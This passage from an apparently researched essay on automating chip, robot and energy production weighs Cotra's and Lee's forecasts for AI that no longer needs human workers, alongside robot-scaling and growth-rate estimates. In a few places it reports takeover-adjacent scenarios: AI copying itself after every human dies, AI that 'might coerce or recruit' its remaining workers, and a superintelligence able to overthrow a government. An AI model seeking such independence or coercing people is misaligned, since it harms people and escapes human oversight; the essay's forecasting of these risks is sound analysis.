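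*Semiconductor Fabs III*, an engineer's account of the job, describes some of this knowledge. To change a process, an engineer proposes the change, gets permission to run some experimental wafers, studies the test results and then asks for approval to apply it to every wafer. Test results also help engineers trace faults. If the threshold voltage (the voltage at which a transistor switches on) is badly off, the problem probably comes from one of the one or two machines that make a thin insulating layer in the transistor. The engineers responsible for that layer then search the machine's signals and maintenance history for the cause.

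Much of this know-how leaves a record in test results, machine signals and maintenance logs. AI could learn from these records without anyone having to explain the know-how in a textbook. The records are less likely to include what a technician notices by touch or sound, or why an engineer decided not to try something.

Cotra first replies that AI systems would already have trained on this knowledge, which changes Lee's scenario. Lee imagines the workers vanishing before they have taught anyone what they know, whereas Cotra expects AI to work alongside them during years of automation. If she is right, the experts would be training their replacements, and their later disappearance would do much less damage.

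Her second reply, that AI could relearn the work by trial and error, is more convincing for some faults than for others. An AI system could test a change to a single step in a short experiment. But if a fault appears only in finished chips, each attempt to fix it could take up to six months. If twenty such faults hid one another, so that they had to be fixed one at a time, fixing them all at six months each would take ten years. Greater intelligence would reduce the number of attempts, but not the time the wafers take to go through production.

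Lee also doubts that the incentive is as strong as Cotra thinks. Replacing a fab's workers would save their salaries, but he asks whether the fab would produce chips much faster without them. Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and Collier adds that attempts to move chipmaking to the United States keep running short of trained workers. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that the main difficulty is transferring the Taiwanese experts' unwritten knowledge. If so, the case for automation seems stronger, because an AI system that had learned the job once could do it in Taiwan and Arizona at the same time.

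The remaining human tasks might not hold back production for long. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who used to do the other nineteen tasks could move to the last one. Unlike the supply of vitamin parts for the lunar factory, the supply of workers for the remaining tasks grows as other tasks are automated.

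Binder assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task. Most of them could pack boxes, but former drivers couldn't do much to repair an EUV machine unless somebody told them how. AI might be able to tell them. Forethought describes a stage in which workers wear cameras and microphones and AI gives each of them instructions in real time. AI would then provide the knowledge while people did the physical work, so the tacit knowledge problem could be solved well before the robot problem. Some maintenance also takes practice, however, and a worker told to tighten a fitting by exactly the right amount may still get it wrong.

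### What robots can do now

Robots have improved a lot at work that used to need people. Binder says language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems learn finer control from recordings of people operating machines remotely, and can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra mentions Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with slight disturbances around them, and expects this technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years.

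A factory would also need to know how often such a robot fails. At an assumed success rate of 96%, a robot that picks up a part every minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, which may be acceptable if a person nearby can deal with the failures. In a twenty-step repair, the same success rate at each step would give the robot only a 44% chance of completing the repair, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. As a warning, Lee points to Waymo, whose self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

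A language model that can direct a robot arm or a drone has some of the general competence that Cotra expects to matter most. But a robot can handle laundry and cardboard with a clumsy grip, so success at these tasks is little evidence that it could do work in which a hand has to feel what it is holding.

### Hands

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra leans towards thinking the main problem is their brains, while Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. He argues that dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly a matter of physics, but that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands manage this with many touch sensors and very fine control.

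Collier summarises from memory the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity. If so, the problem affects robots' brains as well as their bodies, since AI can't train on data that nobody can collect. Collier also mentions a possible answer. Cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but self-driving cars compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Robot hands might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared and other signals that people don't have.

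Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later began using remote-controlled machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable. All of these people did skilled work with tools much cruder than human hands, so a competent AI system ought to be able to do the same.

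This is a good argument because it holds the brain constant and changes only the hand. It shows that many jobs are possible with simple hardware, but not that the work would be fast or cheap. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. The hook also gives its wearer some feedback, through the tension of the cable on the shoulder harness. A robot gripper would need a sensor to get even that much.

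Factories can also adapt tasks to robots' limited dexterity. Binder expects engineers to mount tools directly on robot arms instead of making robots grip handles. Lee partly agrees, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, even if someone had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. A fab would have to ask equipment makers to design machines that robots can open and service. This would be slow, but it wouldn't require robot hands as good as human ones.

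### Durability and repair

Lee's other objection is that robots wear out too quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Nobody will buy a robot for ordinary work if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

Binder's calculation is much more favourable. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces work costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. But this leaves out repairs. Suppose the robot works five days a week and spends the other two in a workshop, at a cost of $2,000 a week. It then does $3,600 worth of work a week and earns $1,600 after repairs, so it pays for itself in about 19 weeks. That would still be an excellent investment, but if each week's repairs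 cost $3,600 or more, the robot would never pay for itself.

Lee's worry and Binder's estimate are therefore compatible over quite a wide range. A robot could be unreliable by human standards and still profitable, as long as repairs are cheap. Part of the price of a repair is labour, which would cost less if other robots could do it. If each robot works 120 hours a week and needs ten hours of repair work by another robot, repairs would occupy about a twelfth of the fleet. If only trained people can do the repairs, every additional robot increases the demand for those people.

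Companies may not want humanoids for most jobs. Lee says a simpler robot is often cheaper and tougher, and can do 90% of a task while a person does the rest, such as putting the box of parts next to it. He therefore treats growth in the number of humanoids as an early sign of full automation. If specialised robots multiply and humanoids don't, he would conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would give more weight to automation of any kind in chip and power production.

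### How fast robot production could grow

Even if robots do become good enough, factories would still have to make them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long that would take. The study, written for the research institute Epoch AI, starts from production in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
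| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend in humanoid robot production is the least reliable. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots couldn't yet do much useful work. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million robots a year in 2031, but Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation much more speculative than the others.

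The paper then looks at how quickly factories have responded to sudden demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Annual growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the shock raised the annual growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber production grew faster, at 4.65-fold a year, but the United States still needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing.

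The wartime comparison could err in either direction. Robots that could do most manual work might attract more money than any army has ever had. But a robot company couldn't order car factories to switch production, as wartime governments could when they needed tanks.

New factories also take time to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Similar projects elsewhere usually take two years or more, although converting an existing American car plant can take only six to ten months.

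The supply of high-precision reducers limits humanoid production more than that of any other component. These gearboxes sit between a motor and a joint and turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. A humanoid in the study needs six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, around 30 times 2025 production. Most other components are much more plentiful.

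Better hands would add to the shortage. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If other companies build similarly complex hands, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. If Binder is right that simple grippers are enough, factories can make more robots from the same parts.

Denain and Rivière combine these constraints in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Lee guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion useful robots. At 10 million a year, making 100 million robots would take ten years, though production would presumably keep growing.

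These estimates assume that people build and run the factories and that AI does not speed up the work. That is sensible for the first few years, when there would be too few capable robots to make much difference. It becomes less realistic once millions of capable robots can help build the next factory.

### Robots that help to build robots

Robotic arms already help to manufacture other robots, as Denain and Rivière note. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", as Freitas and Zachary reported at the time. Fanuc expected the plant to make robots and other equipment worth about $70 million in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. It hoped to reach $300 million a year within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number.

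That plan would have doubled output per person, from $0.7 million to $1.5 million. But the number of people would have doubled too, because production was going to grow faster than the output each person could supervise. Other automated factories of the period also kept a small crew. At the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, a computer directed six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran the system on each shift. The same work would have taken about 30 people by hand.

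Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. They assume that 40,000 people could build these factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Humanoid factories today need far more people for each robot. RoboFab, owned by the American company Agility, makes an estimated 150–500 humanoids a year and aims to make 10,000 with a staff of 500. At RoboFab's planned staffing per square foot, running the 20 factories would take closer to 800,000 people, though larger factories should need fewer people per robot.

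Capable humanoids could take over some of those jobs, and assembly is a natural first step because the work is repetitive and the company controls the building. But a factory that assembles robots from purchased motors, reducers and chips has low closure even if nobody works there. Reducers may be among the easier parts to make automatically, since their tolerances are in micrometres and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chips, by contrast, have features measured in nanometres and come from fabs where engineers still do much of the maintenance by hand.

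## An AI population that needs no human workers

Even a factory where robots build robots may depend on the people who make its chips. Cotra tests whether AI is self-sufficient, without such hidden dependence, by imagining that every human suddenly died. The AI systems would still have their data centres, the industries that supply them, and whatever robots existed that day. They would count as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

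Planned Obsolescence published this definition in January 2026, when some commentators were arguing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already amounted to AGI. Cotra disagreed, but thought the term was too vague to be worth much argument. She wanted a milestone that would reveal how much people still disagree about the near future.

### What the test demands

To do without human workers, AI systems would first need robots that can make repairs. Pumps wear out and transformers fail, so the robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. A data centre with its own solar panels might run for years without this upkeep, but it would eventually need human workers.

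The population also has to grow, not just survive. For a while it could grow on the same hardware, by training smaller models to do the same work or by making its code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, more copies would need more chips, and robots would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build new data centres and power stations. The system would need 100% closure, meaning it could make all its own parts, since nobody outside could send it any that were missing.

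Growth over many orders of magnitude would also require new science. As good mines ran out, the machines would need other materials and sources of power. Heat and pollution from their own industry might threaten them, and so might a solar storm that damaged power grids. Cotra expects such a population to go far beyond human science before it reaches hard physical limits. Her scenario doesn't require the AI systems to become more intelligent, though she thinks they quickly would.

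This means no one can fully check whether the test is met. An observer could find out whether robots can replace a transformer, but not whether they would find a substitute for a mineral that runs out in eighty years.

### Able to do the work but not doing it

Suppose AI could operate and repair every power station, but people still do the work because power companies haven't handed it over. If everyone died, the AI systems would have to build or adapt enough robots to take over before the grid failed. Cotra thinks they might struggle, but might also find a creative solution. Her test depends on the machines the AI systems have, so models that might fail it in this scenario could pass if enough suitable robots already existed.

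Ryan Greenblatt forecasts a similar but slightly more lenient milestone in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His milestone allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories, so the power station case might pass if enough robots were available.

Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage, because people disagree both about whether AI could do the work and about whether companies will hand it over. She expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay this by at most a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities, because the industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work. AI companies could also take over parts of the supply chain that moved too slowly.

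That describes AI companies well, but power companies and mines less well. An AI company that wanted to bypass a slow mine would still have to find another deposit, get permits and dig.

### How many people would have to stay

An AI system that directs people through earpieces fails Cotra's test, because the test leaves nobody to direct. It would pass a weaker version in which AI has all the knowledge and needs people only for physical work. In her debate with Lee, Cotra describes an AI population that depends on a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he hopes nobody would put up with it.

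Lee doesn't accept that number and thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He argues that if a thousand bodies were enough, AI could manage with humanoid robots that broke down every week, by repairing or replacing them. Replacing all thousand every week would take 52,000 robots a year, only about three times as many humanoids as factories made in 2025.

Cotra then explains that she means thousands of people alongside millions of robots, with the people doing odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee still finds this implausible because the jobs are spread across so many places, each of which needs someone on hand. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers. If each needed ten people to cover every shift, one company's machines would require 51,000 people, however little each person did.

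Lee's argument is strongest if an AI population keeps most of the present economy. Much of that economy produces food, clothing, housing and medicine, which AI systems don't need, and they might be able to concentrate the rest in fewer places. But if they still needed tens of millions of human workers, they would also need farms to feed those workers. Lee admits he doesn't know whether they would need millions of workers or hundreds of millions.

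The number of human workers can also be a misleading measure of how much an economy depends on them. A thousand people who carry boxes might be easier to replace than ten who can align the optics in an EUV machine. Suppose an almost automatic economy still needed a few thousand engineers to deal with faults that nobody else understood. If they died, output might hardly fall for a month, but the economy's survival would depend on whether AI systems could learn their jobs before the working machines and spare parts ran out.

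Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research and robots are everywhere, but nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are. She thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. For example, if AI systems still needed a few thousand people, they might be able to coerce or recruit that few.

### A route without robots

Robots might not be the only way for AI systems to do without human workers. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that could replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

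Tiny machines that reproduce like bacteria would solve the closure problem, because they would make all their own parts. A bacterium makes every part of another bacterium from simple chemicals, without a chip factory or a quartz mine, so a very small machine can copy itself in the way von Neumann described. But a bacterium can't run an AI model. The new machines would also have to compute and exchange data, and until they could, the AI systems would still depend on ordinary chips and on whoever made them.

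Lee thinks that enough smart AI would probably find a way to do without human workers, but that this might take a different technological paradigm and decades of work. He compares the problem to flight. Aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird.

Cotra replies that it is hard to be confident the probability is very low. The two disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than any human could discover radically new technology. There is very little evidence about that, whereas robot production at least has a trend to extrapolate. The biological route is a reason not to rule out early dates, but no particular date deserves much weight.

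### What the forecasts are for

Published dates for very powerful AI range from 2027 to the 2070s, but they refer to different events. Many are only about AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to what Cotra calls parity. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a stricter threshold, AI doing more than 99% of the research, and makes deliberately conservative assumptions.

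Other forecasts cover thinking work in general. Lifland and colleagues also give odds for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which they equate with automating all white-collar work. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, has given odds for "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

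Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, describes a more alarming milestone, a superintelligence that could overthrow the government but might still depend on human workers (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

The table shows these next to the forecasts for AI production and self-sufficient AI. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an event will have happened.

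| What the date is for | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers alone preferable to the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI research adequacy | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | Within a couple of years, possibly already passed |
| AI research parity | Cotra, in Redwood Research, 2026 | Median early 2030 |
| AI research parity | Greenblatt, in Redwood Research, 2026 | Median early 2031 |
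| AI research supremacy | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | Within a year of research parity |
| More than 99% of AI research automated | METR, February 2026 | Median late 2032 |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, November 2026 | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Hassabis, in Kanchwala, 2026 | Within two to three years |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
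| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano, in Patel, November 2026 | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Full automation | Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | Median 2040 |
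| AI production parity | Cotra, in Redwood Research, 2026 | Median mid-2032 |
| AI production parity, plus everything needed to win wars | Greenblatt, in Redwood Research, 2026 | Median late 2034 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |

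Much of the spread comes from the first column. Someone could consistently agree with Hassabis about AGI and with Lee about self-sufficient AI, because AI with human-level cognition might still need people to repair its power stations.

Cotra's dates vary with the definition used. Her median for production parity is the middle of 2032, but in the debate she describes her forecast for self-sufficient AI as 50% within ten years, or about 2036. She may have made the two forecasts in different moods, but the milestones also differ. Production parity means that losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people. AI could reach that point and still be unable to go on expanding alone for centuries, as self-sufficiency requires.

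Forecasters disagree somewhat even about the same milestone. Their dates for research parity range from 2027 to early 2031, partly because they made their forecasts at different times. Greenblatt formed his views in February and March 2026. In August, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave only a 50% chance of reaching the project's research milestone before 2029. METR's assessment at Anthropic was then the largest reason for moving the date to 2027.

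Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the milestone will arrive. A straight-line projection of the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. The estimates are fairly close, but the methods rely on much of the same recent evidence from one company, so they could easily all be wrong together.

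The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious, though such forecasters have a poor recent record on AI. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. If that ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. But success at predicting AI models may not carry over to predicting mines and chip factories.

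### From automated research to automated production

The largest disagreement is about how long it would take to get from automated research to automated production. According to Cotra, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but his median estimate for self-sufficient AI is fifty years. Cotra's median estimates for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, and Greenblatt's are nearly four years apart.

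Even those gaps probably overstate the wait that Cotra and Greenblatt expect, because two median dates can be further apart than the median wait between the events. Suppose two steps happen in sequence, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median time to finish the first step is two years. The median time to finish both is twelve, because there is only a 36% chance that both go quickly. These medians are ten years apart, although the second step usually takes two. In a real example from Redwood Research, Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but his median wait between them is about 1.75 years.

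Cotra expects a short wait because, at research parity, AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Their research could produce AI that learns new skills from far less data than today's models need, including how to operate robots, run mines and make chips. Planned Obsolescence concludes that automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

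She also expects companies to automate the physical work while they are still automating research, and her dates depend heavily on this. New fabs take years to build, so two and a half years leaves time for perhaps one round of construction. If companies waited for automated researchers before automating mines and fabs, production parity would probably come later than she thinks.

Cotra's date also looks hard to meet given how many robots could be built by then. If factories made 10 million humanoids in 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible, and output then doubled annually, they would have made roughly 50 million by the middle of 2032. Lee gives two figures for a useful robot workforce, 100 million and a billion, and 50 million is half the smaller one. Cotra's date therefore requires either many specialised machines or an AI population that can manage with fewer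 robots.

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for scaling up robot production leaves at least 30 years of his median to be explained by something else. He doubts that a good enough prototype is close, and he expects people to keep doing the last few per cent of many jobs. Automating those last tasks could take a very long time if hiring someone remained cheaper.

His intuition comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to become widespread. The company has since grown much larger, but the robots still aren't widespread, even though he can't think of any major breakthrough they needed. He suspects that reliability, repairs, human support and thin margins held them back.

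Starship isn't a very good guide to chipmaking, because AI companies want more chips than the fabs can supply, so a lack of profit is much less likely to be the obstacle. Waymo is a better example for Lee's argument. Its self-driving cars work and people want to use them, but Lee still expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get approval to run them in most places.

In a 2025 essay, Erdil questioned Cotra's order of events, in which automated researchers arrive first and then automate the factories. Erdil argued that AI researchers would run short of compute and real-world data, and that only a rapidly growing economy could supply enough of both. On this view, AI would have to automate much of the economy before AI progress could speed up dramatically.

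To estimate when AI would automate all remote work, Erdil calculated that people around the world earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely. The chip designer Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. His median estimate was about 20 years.

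His current median of 2040 for full automation is apparently earlier than that. He also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Patel reports that the two agree that this isn't a huge difference and that society needs a plan either way.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts that any single event in a laboratory would transform the economy. His *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no milestone in an AI company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is plausible for physical work, since an AI system that can design a better mine still has to wait for people or machines to dig it.

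The evidence that changed forecasts in late 2026 was about research, and it is much weaker evidence about factories. If research parity came in 2027 instead of early 2030, but the physical work still took as long as each forecaster previously thought, Cotra's median for production parity would move from mid-2032 to about 2029, and Lee's median for self-sufficient AI would move from about 2076 to 2073. Lee would have reason to change his forecast by more than this only if automated researchers also greatly sped up the physical work.

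A count of the people AI still needs would be better evidence. Cotra would like someone to map AI production in detail, including how automated TSMC is now and how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. The count would have to assume an AI population of fixed size, because chipmaking employment could rise even as each AI system needed fewer workers. If the number is now 30 million, it would have to halve about every nine months to reach 3,000 in ten years.

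## How fast an economy that reproduces itself could grow

Once production needs no people, the size of the workforce stops limiting growth. Binder argues that building factories nobody could staff makes little sense today. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If factories could also make the workers, an economy could invest far more of its output in factories, power stations and robots, and each round of investment would make the next one bigger. The speed of growth would then depend on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

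### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

Governments collect much of the data needed to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis combines the answers into input-output tables. These show how much each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore, electricity and machining. Companion tables show the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

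The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was within a couple of percentage points. So the tables can describe quite well how industries depend on each other, at least over five years.

Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine in the reservoir, also worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow. An economy with only two products, machines and energy, shows how this works. Robots do all the work and count as machines. Each machine can produce one unit of either product per year. Building a machine uses half a unit of energy, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

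Suppose this economy builds 100 machines a year. That occupies 100 machines. The work also takes 50 units of energy, which occupy another 50. So every 150 machines can build 100 new ones a year, or 0.67 for each machine in place. After replacements for the tenth that wears out, the stock grows at

1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57 a year

This is the von Neumann growth rate. It compounds continuously, so the economy grows by 76% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years.

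Suppose a unit of energy takes three machines instead of one. Building 100 machines a year still occupies 100 machines, but supplying the energy occupies 150. The growth rate falls to 1/2.5 − 0.1 = 0.30 a year, and doubling takes 2.3 years. The economy grows about half as fast because one of its inputs ties up more capital, even though building a machine is no harder than before.

With hundreds of products, the same reasoning becomes an equation:

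*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every sector. *Ax* is what the sectors use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital needed for every sector to grow at rate *g*. The von Neumann growth rate is the *g* that solves this equation with positive output in every sector. The solution also gives the required proportions of the sectors. In the first version of the example, two-thirds of the machines make machines and one-third supply energy. In the second, 60% must supply energy.

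### Binder's estimate

Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to 398 sectors of the US economy. It keeps the production methods of 2017 and replaces only the workers. Physical work requires a $30,000 robot body. All work requires compute, which Binder sets at about a thousand trillion operations per second per worker, a central estimate of what would match a human brain. At that figure, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers.

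If companies used their equipment as much as they do now, this economy could grow at a rate of 0.56 a year and double in 1.2 years. If they ran it round the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance and cooling, the rate would be 0.79 and doubling would take under 11 months. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

In an economy that grew this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%.

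Binder then subtracts several things that would slow growth. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Rate at current use | Doubling time | Rate round the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
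| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy. When output doubles every year, materials that spend a year in a half-built factory could have become twice as much capital elsewhere. The table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time because builders add materials throughout construction. An average wait of two years for buildings would alone cut the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

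Consumption makes the largest difference. Economists often model the choice between consuming and investing with the formula (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *g* is the maximum growth rate, *ρ* measures how much people prefer goods now to goods later, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With *ρ* at 0.1 and *η* at 1.5, the formula reduces a maximum rate of 0.59 to 0.33, close to the figure in the table. Competition might push investment higher. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

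In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths, from 0.56 to 0.33 at current use and from 0.79 to 0.46 with round-the-clock use. Growth would still be very fast by present standards, but the effect is larger than Binder suggests in a later essay, which describes the same increase as having no significant effect on growth. Compute could also cost much more than ten times the central estimate, because the plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude.

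Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, found a similar sensitivity in a much simpler model. Using the central estimate of the compute needed to match a human brain, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow explosively, which they defined as 30% a year or more, with the hardware of the time. If matching a brain took ten times as much compute, it probably could not. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, so falling prices would make up for a tenfold underestimate in about eight years.

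### Getting from today's economy to that one

None of these rates would apply immediately after full automation, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries, producing many restaurant meals but few machine tools.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines. Ninety make consumer goods and maintain themselves without growing in number. The other ten belong to an automated sector that reinvests everything and grows at 0.57 a year, as in the first example. This sector reaches 110 machines after 4.2 years, which brings the whole economy to 200, double its starting size. The next doubling, to 400, takes only 1.8 years.

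Binder modelled the transition with 71 sectors. Electricity is a good measure of progress because everything else needs it. Its output grows slowly because the industry is already large and power stations require a lot of capital. Binder finds that electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. His more detailed calculations give roughly four to five years for the first doubling under the most plausible delays and saving rates, without any fall in living standards. With an average delay of a year on all new capital and only 30% of output saved, the first doubling would still take less than seven years.

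During those first years, people might feel poorer because investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive. Factories might also hire more people while the boom lasted.

The four to five years start when machines can already do all the work at a known cost. They don't include the time needed to develop a robot that can repair a lithography machine. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about how long that development will take.

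### Why the economy would not double in six weeks

If Binder's $30,000 robot earns back its price in about six weeks, it seems that the number of robots and the size of the economy could both double every six weeks.

But the robot can earn that much only if it has a factory to work in, with machines, steel and electricity. To double output, the economy has to double those as well, and they pay for themselves much more slowly. Even if robots and compute cost nothing, making their payback time zero, the economy would still take 1.1 years to double at current use (first row of the table).

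Forethought adds that a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company normally spreads that cost over ten years of production, but the stock of robots has to double in one year, the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Building the factory in weeks instead of a year or two would raise it further. Forethought starts with a payback time of five months for a $100,000 robot, and after these corrections estimates a doubling time of one to two years. Cheaper design and management could shorten this to about a year.

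Forethought's other method compares the output of American manufacturing with the capital it uses. In 2022 manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one year with nonstop operation and better management. This matches Binder's result, but the two estimates are not independent, since Binder helped suggest the method. Forethought's estimate also covers only manufacturing, while Binder's tables include the mines and power stations that supply it.

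### Three stages, and what could speed them up

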